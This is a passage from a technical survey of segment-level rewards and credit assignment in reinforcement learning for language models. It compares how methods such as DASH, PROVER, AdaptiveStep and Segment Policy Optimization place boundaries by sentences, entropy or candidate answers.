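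In mathematics, candidate answers can also serve as functional boundaries. Reasoning models often state an answer, keep reasoning, and sometimes abandon it. DASH, a method described in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), searches for phrases such as "the answer is" and checks each candidate answer against the known one. If the correct answer is 15 and the model proposes 15, then 12, then 15 again, the text between the first 15 and the 12 gets a negative advantage, and the text from the 12 to the second 15 gets a positive one. The penalty grows within a wrong segment to as much as three times its starting size. Text before the first candidate gets little or no credit unless the final answer is right.

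Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model and averaged its accuracy on four sets of competition-level problems. DASH raised the average from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% with Dr.GRPO, a variant that corrects a length bias. With Dr.GRPO, however, the score on one set, AIME 2025, fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The gain with GRPO was larger on two other models, at 1.5 and 4.1 points.

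Dividing the text at candidate answers was only one part of the method. Lee and colleagues removed four other features from the GRPO version one at a time, keeping the boundaries the same, and each removal brought the average below that of plain GRPO. The largest drop, to 54.6%, came from removing partial credit for attempts that reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

A language model can also look for functional units that have no marker. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVER, a method in which a judge model compares a successful attempt at a task with failed ones and picks the few turns that seem to have made the difference. The policy then restarts eight times from just before those turns and eight times from just after. If it succeeds more often from the later point, the chosen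 turns get a bonus equal to the difference in success rate.

On household tasks, online shopping and search questions, success rates were 4 to 6 points higher when the judge chose the turns than when Jung and colleagues chose them at random. On the search questions, 62.5% of the judge's choices earned a bonus, compared with 19.5% of the random ones, so some of the gain may come from giving more bonuses. A larger judge model did slightly worse on all three tasks, so picking the right turns doesn't seem to require the strongest model.

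When boundaries depend on what the policy writes, the policy may learn to create more of them. CARL is partly protected because the advantages in an attempt always add up to the final reward minus the initial estimate, however many segments there are. DASH doesn't have this property, so a policy could gain credit by restating a correct answer. Lee and colleagues weaken that incentive by reducing the credit for each repetition.

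### Finding units in ordinary responses

A segment-level reward model for general conversation can't rely on tool calls or checkable answers, so software has to find the segments. Mackenzie and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as a topic segmenter. They numbered the sentences and asked for the numbers where a new topic began, so the model couldn't alter the text. On ten articles they had divided by hand, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and cutting after every five sentences scored 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for near misses.

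These queries date from August 2023, and current models may do much better. But people disagree about where topics change, so even a better model would have no single correct answer to match. The method also sets a minimum length of 50 words, so it would leave the 25-word bread answer whole.

Formatting also causes errors. On documents with tables and other messy content, GPT-3.5 sometimes returned a regular series of numbers that ran past the last sentence. Parsers and discourse segmenters have a similar weakness because many were trained on newspaper articles. A Python function has no noun phrases or causal clauses, and a list item such as "Flour, 500 g" has no verb, but a parser may still return a tree with meaningless boundaries for such text.

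Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The judge in PROVER cost between 4 and 11 US cents per training step, though it chose only one segment from each group of attempts it examined. Segmenting every response in full would cost more, but the preference data would need to be segmented only once.

Discourse structure can also be useful without setting segment boundaries. *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate rewards for PPO. One of the paper's reward models scores surface features that make text readable. The other analyses how the parts of a text relate to one another and compares the patterns with those in human writing. The paper reports that models trained this way write better essays and summaries of long documents than standard and RLHF-trained models. But the method assigns rewards to tokens, so the results provide little evidence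 about whether discourse units make good segments.

No published study appears to compare discourse units with sentences in a segment-level reward model, or to train such a model on topic segments. The closest evidence on discourse units comes from the punctuation baseline of Yin and colleagues, which also produces mostly clauses and did worse than entropy segments on Phi3-mini. Discourse units might do better than punctuation segments because they would keep "Next time," with its instruction. But if most of their cuts coincide with punctuation, as in the bread answer, the few that differ would have to make a large difference to improve the results.

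## Do boundaries make the reward model more accurate?

The arguments for sentences, entropy segments and units of meaning all depend on the assumption that a reward model judges text better at some stopping points than at others. An ordinary reward model trains only on complete responses, so a response that stops early is unlike its training data. If the bread answer stops after "Very hot water", it hasn't made its claim yet. A low score could mean that the answer is heading toward a mistake, or only that complete answers don't end that way. If the answer stops after "kills it", the model at least has a claim to judge.

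A sensible target for the score exists at every point, even in the middle of a word. It is the average score of the complete responses that could follow:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

The value of an unfinished response is the average reward it receives when the SFT model writes the rest. A cut is good for scoring if the reward model's score for the text before it is close to this average. Cutting at the end of a complete unit of meaning might help, but only because the unfinished text then looks more like the finished responses the reward model was trained on.

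### Ordinary reward models on unfinished text

Li and colleagues measured this in *Cascade Reward Sampling*, the 2024 paper that inspired the entropy rule. Their method requires no training. A language model writes a candidate segment, stopping when the entropy of the next token reaches a cutoff or the segment reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model then scores the prompt and the response so far. The method keeps high-scoring candidates, but usually discards low-scoring ones and tries again, so it depends on accurate scores for unfinished text.

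To check those scores, Li and colleagues cut the responses in HH-RLHF preference pairs short and counted how often the preferred one still scored higher. When the cuts were placed using entropy, a Llama 7B reward model was nearly as accurate as on complete responses. It was also more accurate on partial text than self-evaluation by the language model or scoring based on a DPO-trained model's probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on where the text stops, not on how the score is calculated. But both alternatives come from methods that use fixed-length segments, so the comparison changes both the boundaries and the scoring method.

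Prefix scores at entropy cuts also correlated strongly with the scores of the complete responses, and more strongly for longer prefixes. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the complete response includes the prefix, and a long prefix can make up three quarters of it.

From these results they infer that an ordinary reward model approximates the value function at entropy cuts. But they also observe that longer prefixes score higher on average, which counts against this inference, and the method raises its acceptance threshold as the response grows to allow for it. True values would not rise with length on average. Suppose the SFT model's complete responses to a prompt average 5. Some ten-token openings lead to better responses and some to worse, but weighted by how often the model writes them, their values must also average 5. The rise in scores suggests that the reward model gives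 short prefixes lower scores because they are unfinished. This does little harm when the method compares candidates at the same point in a response. It matters more if the change in score becomes a segment's reward, because a segment then gets some reward just for making the response longer.

Li and colleagues also tried ending segments at full stops. They used Mistral 7B and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 rate the responses from 1 to 10.

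| Segments end at | Reward score | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating | Language model calls | Reward model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29 |
| Full stops | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39 |

Splitting at full stops did slightly better than splitting by entropy on all three quality measures but needed 55% more language model calls. The extra calls may explain the better scores, since they suggest that the method tried and rejected more text. Still, the test gives no evidence that an ordinary reward model judges entropy segments more accurately than sentences.

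A shortcut for faster generation roughly tests the effect of badly placed cuts. When the method wrote four responses at once, it ended all four segments together where their average entropy was high, so many cuts must have missed the uncertain tokens in individual responses. The reward score fell from 12.17 to 9.74, though GPT-4's rating fell only from 7.66 to 7.48. The number of reward model calls also halved, so less frequent scoring could have caused some of the decline.

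### How boundaries can drop out of training

Training on segments could make prefix scores more reliable, but only if those scores affect the loss. Whether they do depends on the aggregation function. In the sentence-level model, where a segment's reward is the change in the prefix score $s_k$, the scores at the cuts cancel if every segment has the same weight $w$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w\,(s_k - s_{k-1}) = w\big[(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_K - s_{K-1})\big] = w\,(s_K - s_0)$$

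The result is the same wherever the cuts fall.

We can divide the bread answer with the false claim that very cold water kills yeast into three segments by cutting after each sentence, or by cutting after "Your yeast was" and after "Very cold water kills". The prefix scores are invented.

| | Cuts after sentences | Cuts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix scores, starting from 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, −0.3, 0.6 |
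| Changes in score | 0.7, −0.6, 0.5 | 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 |
| Sum of changes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Average of prefix scores | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With equal weights, both divisions give 0.6. The loss then doesn't depend on the scores at the cuts, so training doesn't directly correct them. A segment-level reward model trained this way would have prefix scores as unreliable as those of an ordinary reward model.

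Unequal weights bring the boundaries back. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the response score becomes

$$0.2\,s_3 + 0.4\,s_2 - 0.4\,s_1 - 0.2\,s_0$$

The score after the first segment now has a negative coefficient, so training pushes $s_1$ down if this is the preferred response. Lowering $s_1$ raises the second segment's reward, $s_2 - s_1$, so a prefix score in such a model need not estimate how good the response is so far.

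Averaging the changes makes the loss depend on the number of cuts, but still not on their positions. According to *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, equal weights turn the model back into a whole-response one. That is true if the weight is the same in both responses of a pair, but an average uses a weight of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of segments in the response. A response whose score rises by 2 over two sentences gets an average of 1, while one whose score rises by 2.4 over four sentences gets 0.6.

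Yin and colleagues average the prefix scores themselves instead of the changes. With this formula the boundaries can't drop out, because every prefix score counts. It is also closer to the sentence-level model's formula than it looks, since an average of prefix scores can be rewritten as a weighted sum of changes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k = s_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{K-k+1}{K}\,(s_k - s_{k-1})$$

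For three segments the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the sentence cuts in the example give $0.7 - 0.4 + 0.17 = 0.47$, as in the table. Yin and colleagues' formula gives the most weight to early changes because they carry over into every later prefix score, while the sentence-level model learns its weights from the data. Favoring early changes could be a drawback when the preferred response wins because of its ending, since the loss is also lower when the model scores that response's opening above the other's.

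### Testing the aggregation functions

The paper on the sentence-level model tested its formula by replacing the changes in score with raw prefix scores, the attention weights with a plain average, or both. With both replaced, the formula is the one Yin and colleagues use, applied to sentences. This version scored 40.10%, against 44.0% for a whole-response reward model, and the paper concludes that its two additions are effective.

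These models were tested on both RewardBench and AlpacaEval, and it is unclear from the text which benchmark the two percentages come from. Each RewardBench test is a choice between two responses, so an accuracy of 40% would be worse than guessing. The figures are therefore almost certainly AlpacaEval win rates against the full method, which would measure the policies trained with the reward models and only indirectly the accuracy of the reward models.

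Even on that reading, the 44.0% for the whole-response reward doesn't match the main results, where the full method beat it 58.5% of the time, leaving it 41.5%. The gap between the two models is therefore either 3.9 percentage points or 1.4. With 805 prompts, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so neither gap is convincing.

Another test suggests the opposite. The researchers retrained the reward models without the special marker at the end of each sentence, then compared policies trained on these models with one trained on the whole-response reward.

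| Formula, without the marker | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of prefix scores | 57.63% | 49.78% |
| Prefix scores with attention weights | 52.67% | 49.76% |
| Changes with attention weights | 54.91% | 52.24% |

Here the plain average of prefix scores had the highest raw win rate, though it had apparently lost to the whole-response reward when the marker was present. After the adjustment for length, all three formulas nearly tie with the whole-response reward and with one another. The marker may interact with the formula, or the differences may be noise, so these tests don't establish that one formula is better than another.

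### Training on one unit and scoring another

The sentence-level work, like that of Yin and colleagues, includes a reward model trained on one unit and used to score another. The table gives the full sentence-level method's win rate against each alternative, so a lower figure means a better alternative.

| Reward model trained on | Used to score | Full method's win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
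| No reinforcement learning | | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Whole responses | Sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Whole responses | Whole responses | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Sentences | Whole responses | 55.8% | 53.4% |

Scoring sentences with a whole-response model produced a policy that won only 23.5% of its comparisons with the full method, barely more than the 20.9% the SFT model won without any reinforcement learning. In Yin and colleagues' version, which used entropy segments, training lowered the policy's scores on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard score fell from 25.1% to 11.1%.

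The two failures probably have different causes. Yin and colleagues use raw prefix scores as rewards and sum them over the response. If unfinished text tends to score below average, each extra segment lowers the total reward, and the policy learns to stop early. That would explain why its answers shrank to less than half their original length.

The sentence-level study uses changes in score, which add up to the score of the complete response, $s_K$, so stopping early brings no such benefit. Inaccurate prefix scores should add noise to the policy update there, but no bias. The update gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the rewards from that point on, minus the KL penalty. A whole-response model has no attention weights, so these rewards are presumably plain changes, and a token in sentence $k$ gets $s_K - s_{k-1}$, whereas with a whole-response reward it would get $s_K$. The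 difference, $s_{k-1}$, depends only on text that the policy wrote before the sentence began, so on average it can't favour one choice within the sentence over another.

The poor result suggests that the segment rewards added a lot of noise, unless another part of the update, such as clipping, turned some of that noise into bias. It also shows that a whole-response model can be unsuitable for scoring segments even when the segment rewards add up to the full score. *SCAR* had more success with such a model, perhaps because Shapley values average many scores for each segment.

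Segment-level training therefore seems necessary for scoring segments, but it is less clear whether it also makes the model better at judging complete responses. The sentence-level model did beat the whole-response model on RewardBench, and its largest lead was on reasoning, at more than 4%. In best-of-32 sampling, it led by over 5%.

But the advantage largely disappeared when the segment-trained models scored complete responses in reinforcement learning. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the segment-trained model and the ordinary one led to almost the same length-controlled win rate. In the sentence-level study, the sentence-trained model did slightly better than the ordinary one before adjusting for length and slightly worse after. Most of the benefit of segment rewards seems to come from giving the policy feedback within the response rather than from judging the whole response more accurately.

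### Step boundaries in mathematics

Neither study measured the accuracy of a segment-trained model on unfinished responses, because nobody had labelled them. In mathematics, software can produce such labels by stopping a solution partway, having a language model finish it several times, and checking how many of the answers are right. Process reward models train on labels like these, usually with one label per line. Two studies from 2025 instead put the labels at tokens the language model was uncertain about.

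*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts at the 2% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability when it wrote them. Each of these uncertain tokens ends a step, so the reward model can judge a choice as soon as the policy has made it. In Yin and colleagues' rule, the uncertain token begins a segment instead. From each cut, a language model completes the solution eight times, and the label is positive if any completion reaches the right answer.

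The resulting steps rarely correspond to lines. In solutions by a Mistral model, line breaks made up only 2.7% of the uncertain tokens. Mathematical formulas made up 21%, though they were less than 4% of all tokens. In code, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, mostly where the comments outlined the next lines of code.

Liu and colleagues then moved the scoring points without retraining the reward models. Each model chose among 64 solutions to each problem, judging a solution by its lowest score at any scoring point. The figures are the percentages of problems solved, apparently on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

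| Reward model | Trained at | Scored at its usual points | Scored at five random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama | Uncertain tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| ER-PRM, Llama | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral | Uncertain tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |

Moving the scoring points changed the result by about one percentage point at most, and one model did better at random points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each figure has a standard error of almost a point. Unfamiliar stopping points thus seem to affect process reward models much less than whole-response models, probably because process reward models were trained on labels for unfinished text.

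These results don't show whether training the reward model at uncertain tokens works better than training it at line breaks. AdaptiveStep was 1.75 points ahead with Llama and 0.68 points behind with Mistral, and the published models it was compared with, ER-PRM and Math-Shepherd, were trained on different data.

Training at uncertain tokens had a clearer advantage when the reward model was used to choose individual tokens. In this test, whenever the language model had low confidence in its next token, the reward model scored the most likely candidates and selected one. With a Mistral model writing the solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was 77.10% without any reward model. It fell to 75.66% with Math-Shepherd and 75.13% with ER-PRM, but rose to 77.33% and 79.53% with the two AdaptiveStep models. On MATH500, a harder set of 500 problems, all four reward models improved accuracy by similar amounts.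 Training at uncertain tokens may be worth the extra effort when the score has to guide a choice in the middle of a line.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, made a better-controlled comparison with Math-Shepherd by training their own version of it on the same problems and base models. Their method writes a solution by always taking the most likely token, except where the entropy exceeds 1.0. There it branches on the two most likely tokens. It labels each fragment of the resulting tree based on the final answers that follow from it. A variant samples tokens at random between branch points.

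The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy is how often the reward model correctly judges whether a finished solution is right, and best-of-64 is the share of problems solved when the reward model picks one of 64 solutions.

| Training data | Accuracy, 7B | Best-of-64, 7B | Accuracy, 72B | Best-of-64, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 62.9% | 46.2% | 77.8% | 60.4% |
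| Entropy cuts, likeliest tokens | 56.2% | 50.6% | 88.4% | 64.7% |
| Entropy cuts, sampled tokens | 59.2% | 50.1% | 76.4% | 60.3% |

With 72 billion parameters, the main method is 10.6 points more accurate than Math-Shepherd, but the variant with sampled tokens is slightly less accurate than Math-Shepherd. Both use the same entropy rule to choose segment boundaries, so the rule alone can't explain the gain.

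At 7 billion parameters, the main method has the lowest accuracy but selects solutions best. It accepted only 13% of the correct solutions, which suggests that its scores were too low overall but still ranked solutions well. Both entropy variants beat Math-Shepherd on selection by about four points at this size. This is some evidence for entropy cuts, though the branching also gave these variants different training solutions.

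A reward model can select solutions well without dividing them into steps. In the same best-of-64 test, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which scores whole responses and was trained on far more data, picked a correct answer for 67.9% of the problems, more than any of the process reward models.

Work from 2026 mostly addresses the practical problem that the policy may stop writing the markers that divide its steps. *ExpRL* (2026) scores steps separated by the marker "###". After training, many responses contained only one step or none, which left the reward model with few or no intermediate points to score. The study attributes this mainly to a length penalty, since the markers remained common when a related model trained without it. *InfoDensity* (2026) replaces blank lines with 50-token chunks during reinforcement learning because an exploring policy may format its text irregularly. *PRPO* uses a process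 reward model to score segments cut at entropy peaks, so its scoring points may differ from those the reward model trained on. That mismatch may do little harm, judging by Liu and colleagues' test with random points.

### Do the two RLHF studies disagree about sentences?

Yin and colleagues conclude that sentence rewards don't generally improve on a whole-response reward, but *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* reports that they do. The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

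| | Yin and colleagues | The sentence-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter | Full stops, commas, colons, line breaks and other punctuation | SaT, a trained sentence splitter |
| Segment's reward | Prefix score | Change in prefix score |
| Aggregation in training | Plain average | Attention weights |
| Policy update | PPO with a value model | REINFORCE++, which has no value model |
| Policy | Phi3-mini Instruct, 3.8B | Llama 3.2 3B after SFT |
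| Reward model | Phi3-mini Instruct, 3.8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Preference data | A mixture of public datasets | UltraFeedback |

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. On AlpacaEval, sentence or punctuation rewards beat the whole-response reward in both studies before the adjustment for length. After the adjustment, both comparisons are close to a tie, and chance could explain either difference. The sentence and punctuation rewards probably led to longer answers, which judges liked, without improving them much otherwise.

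Any remaining disagreement could come from the splitter, because comma-separated fragments such as "Next time," are hard to judge. The aggregation function is a less likely cause. Yin and colleagues' entropy segments did well with a plain average of prefix scores, so averaging can't be harmful in general.

### Separating the boundary from the scoring rule

An experiment to separate the effect of the boundaries from that of the formula would train several reward models from the same base model on the same preference data, with the same marker at every cut. It would compare cuts at sentence ends, entropy peaks and random positions, with all three rules making the same number of cuts in a given response. Testing each rule with two formulas, the average of prefix scores and the attention-weighted changes, would take six reward models, plus a whole-response model for comparison.

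Each model should then score the same set of unfinished responses, some stopping at sentence ends, some at entropy peaks and some at random tokens. If each model were tested only at its own kind of boundary, one could seem better just because its stopping points were easier to score. The SFT model could complete each unfinished response 16 times, and a separate judge could score the completions to provide the target. The attention-weighted models' scores for unfinished responses don't necessarily measure the quality of the text so far, so the fairest test for all the models is whether the change in score from one stopping point to the next matches the change in the target.

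If sentence ends are easier places to judge, even the whole-response model should be more accurate there than at random tokens. If training at sentence ends improves the reward model, models trained there should beat those trained at random positions with both formulas for combining scores. If they do better with only one formula, the benefit also depends on how the scores are combined.

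## Does the place of a cut matter, or only the number of cuts?

Most published comparisons of segmenters change both the number of cuts and where they fall. Raising Yin and colleagues' entropy cutoff removes cuts, and so does lengthening Chai and colleagues' windows, so varying either setting doesn't show whether a better result came from the cuts' positions or their number. If only the number matters, developers can cut at fixed token intervals and don't need sentence splitters, parsers or entropy.

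The best-controlled experiments suggest that the place of a cut matters as well as the number of cuts. But these experiments were on tool use and reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, and only some of their findings apply to preference rewards.

Segment length can affect training even when the cuts are equally well placed. If two segments have the same advantage and the update applies it in full to every token, a 16-token segment has four times the total weight of a four-token one. *SHARPO* (2026), a method for training agents, corrects for this by multiplying each segment's weight by the average segment length divided by that segment's length. If the average is 10 tokens, the factors are 0.625 and 2.5, and both segments end up with a total weight of 10. Without a correction like this, a rule that produces uneven segments also changes how much each part of the response counts.

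### Counting uncertain tokens

*Segment Policy Optimization* trains models on mathematics problems without a value model. To measure what a segment contributed, the policy finishes the solution nine times from the start of the segment and nine times from its end. The segment's advantage is the change in the success rate $\hat V$:

$$\hat A_k = \hat V(\text{end of segment } k) - \hat V(\text{start of segment } k)$$

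If three of the nine solutions are right before the segment and six after it, the advantage is 0.33.

According to the paper, the problem with fixed token counts is that a short window may contain only tokens the policy was almost certain to write. The success rate then hardly changes from the start of the window to the end, and the extra completions are wasted. They can also do harm. The difference between two success rates, each estimated from nine samples, has a standard error of up to 0.24, so a segment that made no difference to success can get a sizeable advantage by chance.

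The paper's alternative counts only uncertain tokens. A "cutpoint" is a token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, and a segment ends after every five cutpoints. A segment can therefore end in the middle of a phrase or a calculation.

An example in the appendix, a problem about a woman selling trees, shows why cutting where the model is unsure might help. The model should multiply 24 maple trees by $300, but it writes 600 instead of 24, and it is unsure at the digit 6. On the next line it makes the opposite mistake, multiplying 24 pine trees by $200 when there are 600, but it gives every token a probability above 0.9. Cutting at line breaks would use completions on that line, where the success rate barely changes.

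The researchers compared three rules on GSM8K, using a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Counting cutpoints gave higher accuracy than cutting at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens. They did not match the number of segments across the rules. The fixed-length rule produced three segments per response, and the cutpoint rule produced fewer.

This mismatch strengthens the evidence that place matters, because more cuts seem to help. Ending a segment after every two cutpoints worked slightly better than after every five, and ending it after every 100 worked much worse. If a typical response had fewer than three five-cutpoint segments, it had fewer than about 15 cutpoints, so ending a segment after every 100 usually meant no cuts at all. Most of the gain apparently came from the first cut or two. If only the number of cuts mattered, the three fixed windows should have done at least as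 well as the cutpoint rule.

However, another part of the method complicates the comparison. Within each segment, only the cutpoint tokens receive the advantage. The researchers tried the same mask with GRPO, which gives the whole response one advantage:

| Advantage computed for | All tokens receive it | Only cutpoints receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segments of five cutpoints | 55.0% | 56.7% |

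Segments add 9.3 percentage points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Choosing which tokens to learn from therefore provides much of the same benefit without any boundaries.

For long solutions, the paper returns to fixed windows, now of 600 tokens. A window that long almost always contains some uncertain tokens, and equal lengths suit the sampling scheme. With a context limit of about 2,000 tokens, this version solved 73.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. Where the cuts fall may matter less once every segment is long enough to contain several decisions.

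### Decay only at the boundaries

Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, keep PPO's value model but rely on its predictions at fewer points. Ordinary GAE multiplies later changes in value by $\lambda$ at every token. Their version does so only where a new segment begins:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ starts a segment}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

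A segment starts at any token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 100 tokens away keeps 0.6% of its weight under ordinary GAE, which discounts by $\lambda$ at every token. Discounting by $\lambda$ only at boundaries keeps 77% if there are five in between. Each token has its own advantage, whereas all tokens in one of Chai and colleagues' macro actions share the same advantage.

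They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged its scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, at an earlier training step | 38.08 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.76 |
| PPO, $\lambda$ adjusted to response length | 38.89 |
| Decay only at boundaries | 40.98 |

The comparison with $\lambda = 1$, which Chai and colleagues did not make, is useful because that setting has no decay. Decaying at a few boundaries did better than both no decay and decay at every token. But the margin is modest, two of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each, and the length-adjusted version of PPO scored higher on a third set.

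A theorem in the paper explains why fewer boundaries might help. Suppose every segment has $M$ tokens, the response has $T$ tokens, and the value model's error at a distance $d$ from the end is at most $\alpha e^{d/\beta}$. The bias in the first token's advantage is then at most

$$\alpha e^{T/\beta}\left[1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}\right]$$

Segment length affects only the factor in brackets. Here are its values for $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\beta = 100$:

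| Tokens per segment, $M$ | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary GAE) | 1.83 |
| 20 | 1.18 |
| 200 | 1.01 |

The 1 in the brackets comes from the value model's error before the first token. That error is the same whatever the policy writes next, so it can't favour one choice over another. Only the rest of the factor can mislead training, and it falls from 0.83 to 0.18 when segments grow from one token to 20.

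The bound assumes equal segments, so it can't be used to decide where to cut. It also always favours longer segments, with the whole response as the best one, because it omits variance, which is the reason for setting $\lambda$ below 1.

The algebra behind the theorem is more informative than the bound. Write $\varepsilon_0$ for the value model's error at the start and $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$ for its errors at the boundaries, wherever they fall. The same steps then give

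$$\text{bias} = -\varepsilon_0 + (1-\lambda)\big(\varepsilon_1 + \lambda \varepsilon_2 + \lambda^2 \varepsilon_3 + \dots\big)$$

The place of a cut matters if the value model is more accurate at some tokens than at others. Gong and colleagues describe their boundaries as more reliable points for estimating value, but they don't report the value model's error at those boundaries.

In their closest test, they evaluated the advantages instead. They took random stretches of text, ran 32 completions from each end to estimate the true change in success rate, and compared this with the advantages each method gave the tokens in between. Segmental estimates correlated most strongly with the estimated change, above ordinary GAE at every $\lambda$ they tried. But the test did not include segmental estimates with randomly placed boundaries, so it supports having fewer boundaries more than it supports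 putting them at unlikely tokens.

The method beat the baselines on a 4-billion-parameter model at probability thresholds of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so it doesn't depend on an exact number of cuts. In another test on that model, cutting at tokens with a probability below 0.5 worked better than cutting at newlines or every 200 tokens. Segment lengths were not matched in this test either, and the 200-token windows were probably much longer than the other segments. The paper is also inconsistent about fixed windows. According to its appendix, all three rules learned faster than PPO with $\lambda = 1$, but according to its conclusion, uniform segments failed to improve sample efficiency.

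### Four rules in one method

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* compares more segmentation rules, with the rest of the method unchanged. Its policy is a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, trained on the geometry problems in Geo3K. The probability rule, taken from *Segment Policy Optimization*, closes a segment after a set number of unlikely tokens.

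| Boundaries | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.60 | 39.15 | 30.58 |
| Newlines | 41.60 | 46.09 | 42.13 |
| Numbered steps | 41.60 | 48.10 | 42.77 |
| Low-probability tokens | 44.43 | 44.97 | 41.62 |
| High-entropy tokens | 52.75 | 47.30 | 45.81 |

High-entropy boundaries score highest on two of the three benchmarks, with an eight-point lead on Geo3K. But this rule cuts at 30% of tokens, so its segments average about three tokens, while a line or a numbered step can run to dozens. Two of the other rules also left the policy slightly worse on Geo3K than before training, so they are weak baselines there.

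The number of cuts matters in this method. Accuracy on Geo3K rose as the share of tokens used as boundaries increased from 10% to 30%, then fell as the share increased further. But there is no comparison with a fixed window of three tokens, which would make about as many cuts as the 30% setting. Chai and colleagues had success with short windows, so a fixed window could plausibly perform as well.

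### A new meaning or a decision?

An uncertain token might be a good place to cut for either of two reasons. Yin and colleagues and Gong and colleagues treat it as the start of a new unit of meaning, while *Segment Policy Optimization* treats it as a decision that can change the outcome. An uncertain token can be both, but often it is only one or neither.

| Uncertain token | Starts a new unit? | Changes the outcome? |
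|---|---|---|
| The first word of a proof, which commits it to induction or contradiction | Yes | Often |
| "Next" in the bread answer, if "To test it" would lead to the same advice | Yes | No |
| A digit in a multiplication | No | Yes |
| "Big" where "large" would do | No | No |

Research on reasoning models mostly treats uncertain tokens as decisions and calls them forking tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained Qwen3 models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but updated the policy only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked better than updating on every token for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The result shows that uncertain tokens carry much of the learning signal. But this method, like the cutpoint mask, used no segments, so the result doesn't show that a segment should begin at each uncertain token.

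The high-entropy words fit either explanation. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found high entropy at connecting words such as "since", "therefore" and "thus", and low entropy in word endings, code and parts of formulas. A connecting word may begin a new step, but choosing "thus" over "therefore" doesn't change the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens that help plan a solution and found that most had high entropy. But fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the rest only varied the phrasing.

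Whether to exclude digits depends on which explanation we choose. *ARES* (2025) counts uncertain tokens to decide how much a model should reason, but it includes only words from a fixed list, such as "however" and "therefore". It excludes digits because they have little meaning by themselves. That filter makes sense for finding where a new step begins, but for credit assignment it would discard the digit 6 that caused the error in the tree problem.

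Placing cuts by entropy alone can also produce too many. *GEAR* (2026) found that this broke coherent reasoning into many short, noisy segments. Its method therefore starts a segment where the policy's predictions differ sharply from a teacher's, and uses entropy only to decide where the segment ends.

Resampling can distinguish a decision from a choice of wording. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the model rewrite a sentence and continue, then measures how much the outcome changes. One version counts only rewrites that differ in meaning, because some rewrites barely change the sentence. Resampling takes too many completions to run on every response during training, but researchers could use it on a sample to check how many of a segmenter's cuts fall at decisions.

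### Choosing the number first

Two methods from 2026 set the number of segments directly. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) first divides a reasoning trace at newlines or other keywords. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until a chosen number remain, such as 40. Suppose the bread answer starts as three sentences with total entropies of 7.1, 12.8 and 12.6, based on the invented values used earlier. One merge would join the first two sentences, leaving the diagnosis and the advice as segments.

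Ielanskyi and colleagues start from keywords to avoid what they call the "trap of synonyms", where entropy is high but every likely continuation means the same thing. They reward segments that make a known solution and its answer more probable. Compared with GRPO, this raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but lowered it from 60.0% to 58.3% on the 2025 AIME. They did not compare different ways of cutting.

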